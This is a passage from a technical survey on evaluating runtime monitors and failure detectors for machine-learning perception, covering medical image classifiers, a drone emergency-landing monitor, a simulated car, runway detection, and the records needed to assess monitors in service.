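HazardDev detected the shift equally well in the first two rows, though the loss of accuracy was more than six times as large in the first. Across all 16 combinations, the Pearson correlation between its AUROC and the drop in C-index was 0.258, and the Spearman rank correlation was 0.050. Without the first row, the Pearson correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about −0.08.

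These results show that good separation can occur with a small loss of accuracy, and poor separation with a large one, but they don't establish how strong the relationship is in general. Even if the 16 combinations were independent, a correlation of 0.258 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, and the combinations share many of the same patients. The drops in accuracy are also uncertain because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had the cancer return in the surrounding region, so a test set of 100 would contain about six such cases. HazardDev's AUROC stayed below 0.65 in all 16 combinations, so the results can't show whether a much better detector would track the loss of accuracy more closely.

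### Errors on familiar medical images

A hospital can avoid relying on that relationship by testing how well a score finds the classifier's errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, did this on curated images of the kind each classifier was trained for. They compared MSP with eight alternatives on six datasets:

- colon tissue in nine classes, with training and test images from different clinical centres
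- kidney cells in eight classes
- slices of abdominal CT scans, classified by organ
- breast ultrasound images, classified as normal, benign or malignant
- chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia
- photographs of the retina with or without sight-threatening diabetic disease

The eight alternatives included DOCTOR, ConfidNet, ensembles and several methods that estimate uncertainty in the network's parameters. None beat MSP consistently across the datasets. Some did better on individual datasets, but Bernhardt and colleagues only plot those results and don't say how many there were. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, did well on some datasets but clearly worse than MSP on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. None of the methods retested with two other network designs beat MSP consistently either.

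MSP's strong results here are consistent with its weak scores in *OpenMIBOOD*, because this study tested how well it finds wrong predictions, while *OpenMIBOOD* tested how well it finds out-of-distribution images. MSP was hard to beat, but that doesn't make it adequate. Detectors reached an AUROC above 0.75 for errors on every dataset, but on most datasets they still missed a high share of errors when the system referred 20% of the correct predictions to a person.

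Bernhardt and colleagues chose AUROC because AURC also rewards a more accurate classifier. For instance, an ensemble raised accuracy on the CT slices from 90.2% to 92.1% but did not consistently rank errors better across the datasets. AUROC suits a hospital that has already chosen its classifier and needs only a confidence score, while AURC, which Jaeger and colleagues recommend, suits one choosing the classifier and score together.

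### Choosing a place for a drone to land

All these medical tests give every error of the same kind equal weight, but in a working system some errors have no effect. A drone that mistakes a road for grass, for example, does no harm if it lands somewhere else.

In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet designed a four-step procedure for a drone that has to land in a city. They had worked out the safety requirements in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021).

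1. The drone takes a photograph from about 50 metres up, and a network labels every pixel as road, tree, building and so on. To save time, it works on a reduced copy of the photograph.
2. A program finds spots without roads, cars or buildings and ranks them by how hazardous they look.
3. A monitor runs the network again on the best spot at full resolution and rejects the spot if it finds an unsafe pixel.
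4. If the monitor rejects that spot, it checks the next. If it rejects them all, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The network labels individual pixels rather than whole images, and the monitor is meant to detect wrong labels rather than out-of-distribution images. The test used 70 curated photographs, first unaltered and then with five kinds of artificial fault. It didn't involve a real or simulated flight.

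The researchers also tried two other checks. One treats a pixel as unsafe if the network gives similar scores to a safe and an unsafe label. The other repeats the labelling with random units of the network switched off. They gave each landing spot a true hazard score, which was 1 if the spot contained anything unsafe and at most 0.5 otherwise. The safety gain in the table is how much the monitor reduced this score on average.

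| Photographs | Monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Full resolution only | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Unaltered | With both extra checks | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 |
| Shifted pixels | Full resolution only | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | With both extra checks | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | Full resolution only | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
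| Motion blur | With both extra checks | 96.6% | 54.1% | 0.008 |

The stricter monitor rejected more of the unsafe spots in all three cases, yet the drone ended up in a more hazardous place on average. The monitor also rejected more of the safe spots, which could leave the drone with only a worse spot or the parachute. On the photographs with shifted pixels, the stricter monitor had a higher F1 score (0.739 versus 0.729) but lost 60% of the safety gain.

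With only 70 photographs, the small difference on the unaltered ones means little. Stricter checking sometimes helped. On brightened photographs, adding only the check for undecided pixels raised the gain from 0.144 to 0.164. Time also matters, because a drone in trouble can't wait long. On unaltered photographs, the full-resolution check took about two seconds on average, while the version with both extra checks took 36 seconds.

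### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, generalised this approach into three measures. Let $S$ be the safety score of what follows a prediction and $M$ the score for progress with the system's task. The subscript $f$ stands for the model alone, $f,m$ for the model with its monitor, and $*$ for a model that is always right. Averaged over all situations,

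$$\text{safety gain}=\mathbb{E}[S_{f,m}-S_f],$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\mathbb{E}[S_*-S_{f,m}],$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\mathbb{E}[M_f-M_{f,m}].$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the earlier example of 11,000 images, suppose each accepted wrong answer counts as one unit of lost safety and each withheld right answer as one unit of lost availability. The imperfect detector then has a safety gain of 0.17, a residual hazard of 0.10 and an availability cost of 0.07. The perfect OOD detector has a safety gain of 0.09, a residual hazard of 0.18 and no availability cost.

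Someone has to decide what the scores count, and Guerin and colleagues tried two definitions for the drone and two for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They left availability out for the drone because the only purpose of an emergency landing is safety.

| System | What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unsafe spots rejected or accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used |
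| Drone | Safety of the spot finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used |
| Car | Errors in detecting pedestrians | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The drone's monitor removed 81% of the hazard when scored on rejected spots, but only 34% when scored on where the drone would land.

Only the car test simulated a whole system in operation. In the simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector detects a person in its path. The monitor stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with rain, glare, sensor faults and other disturbances. The monitor prevented about four of the roughly eight collisions that would have happened without it.

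The monitor also cut driving time by 80%, although false alarms affected only 6.5% of frames. The loss was so large because a single false alarm ended the run. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, half of the runs would stop within about ten of the planned 220 frames. A real car could start again after a false alarm, so the 80% is specific to this simulation. But testing on separate images can't measure how false alarms add up over a journey.

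In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) later applied the same measures to runway detection in synthetic landing images, but did not simulate a system. Three monitors work in sequence. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the specified limits, another checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, detail and edges are unusual, and the last checks whether the network's internal values are unusual. Because the evaluation treats each image separately, it measures the share of errors caught and of good answers rejected, but not whether the aircraft would land safely.

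### What a record from service would need to contain

None of these medical, drone, car or runway studies used records from a detector running in a deployed system. Some of the data needed for such a study may already exist. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that companies commonly store huge numbers of camera frames during operation, then label them and retrain the model.

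Some of the frames that the detector accepts would also have to be kept, because rejected frames alone don't show how many errors it missed. Suppose a classifier in service receives 100,000 images, its detector rejects 6,000, and people find that the classifier was wrong on 500 of those. If the operator also labels 2,000 random images from the 94,000 that the detector accepted and finds 20 errors, the estimate is 940 missed errors. The detector then caught about 35% of all errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 26% to 47%.

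A useful record would therefore include:

- the prediction, the detector's score and the threshold for every image, along with the versions of the classifier and detector, so that others can work out what a different threshold would have done
- the correct answer for a random sample of accepted and rejected images, and the chance that each had of entering the sample
- the kind of problem in each labelled image, such as a new class, a blurred picture or an ordinary mistake, so that the threat mixture can be estimated
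- the time, place and camera, to show when the familiar images changed
- what the system or a person did after each alarm, how long it took, and what harm followed from errors that got through

Comparing a new detector with the old one also requires the images themselves, which hospitals may be unable to share for privacy reasons. For some medical images, the correct answer is known only after a biopsy or months of follow-up.

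Measuring the safety gain is harder still, because nobody sees what would have happened without the monitor. A simulation can replay the same scene with and without it. In service, an operator could first let the monitor record its decisions without acting on them, while existing safeguards stay in place. That would show which errors it would have caught and which correct answers it would have withheld, but not how staff would respond to its alarms. To learn that, the operator would have to turn on the alarms for randomly chosen shifts or sites and compare outcomes with those in the rest.
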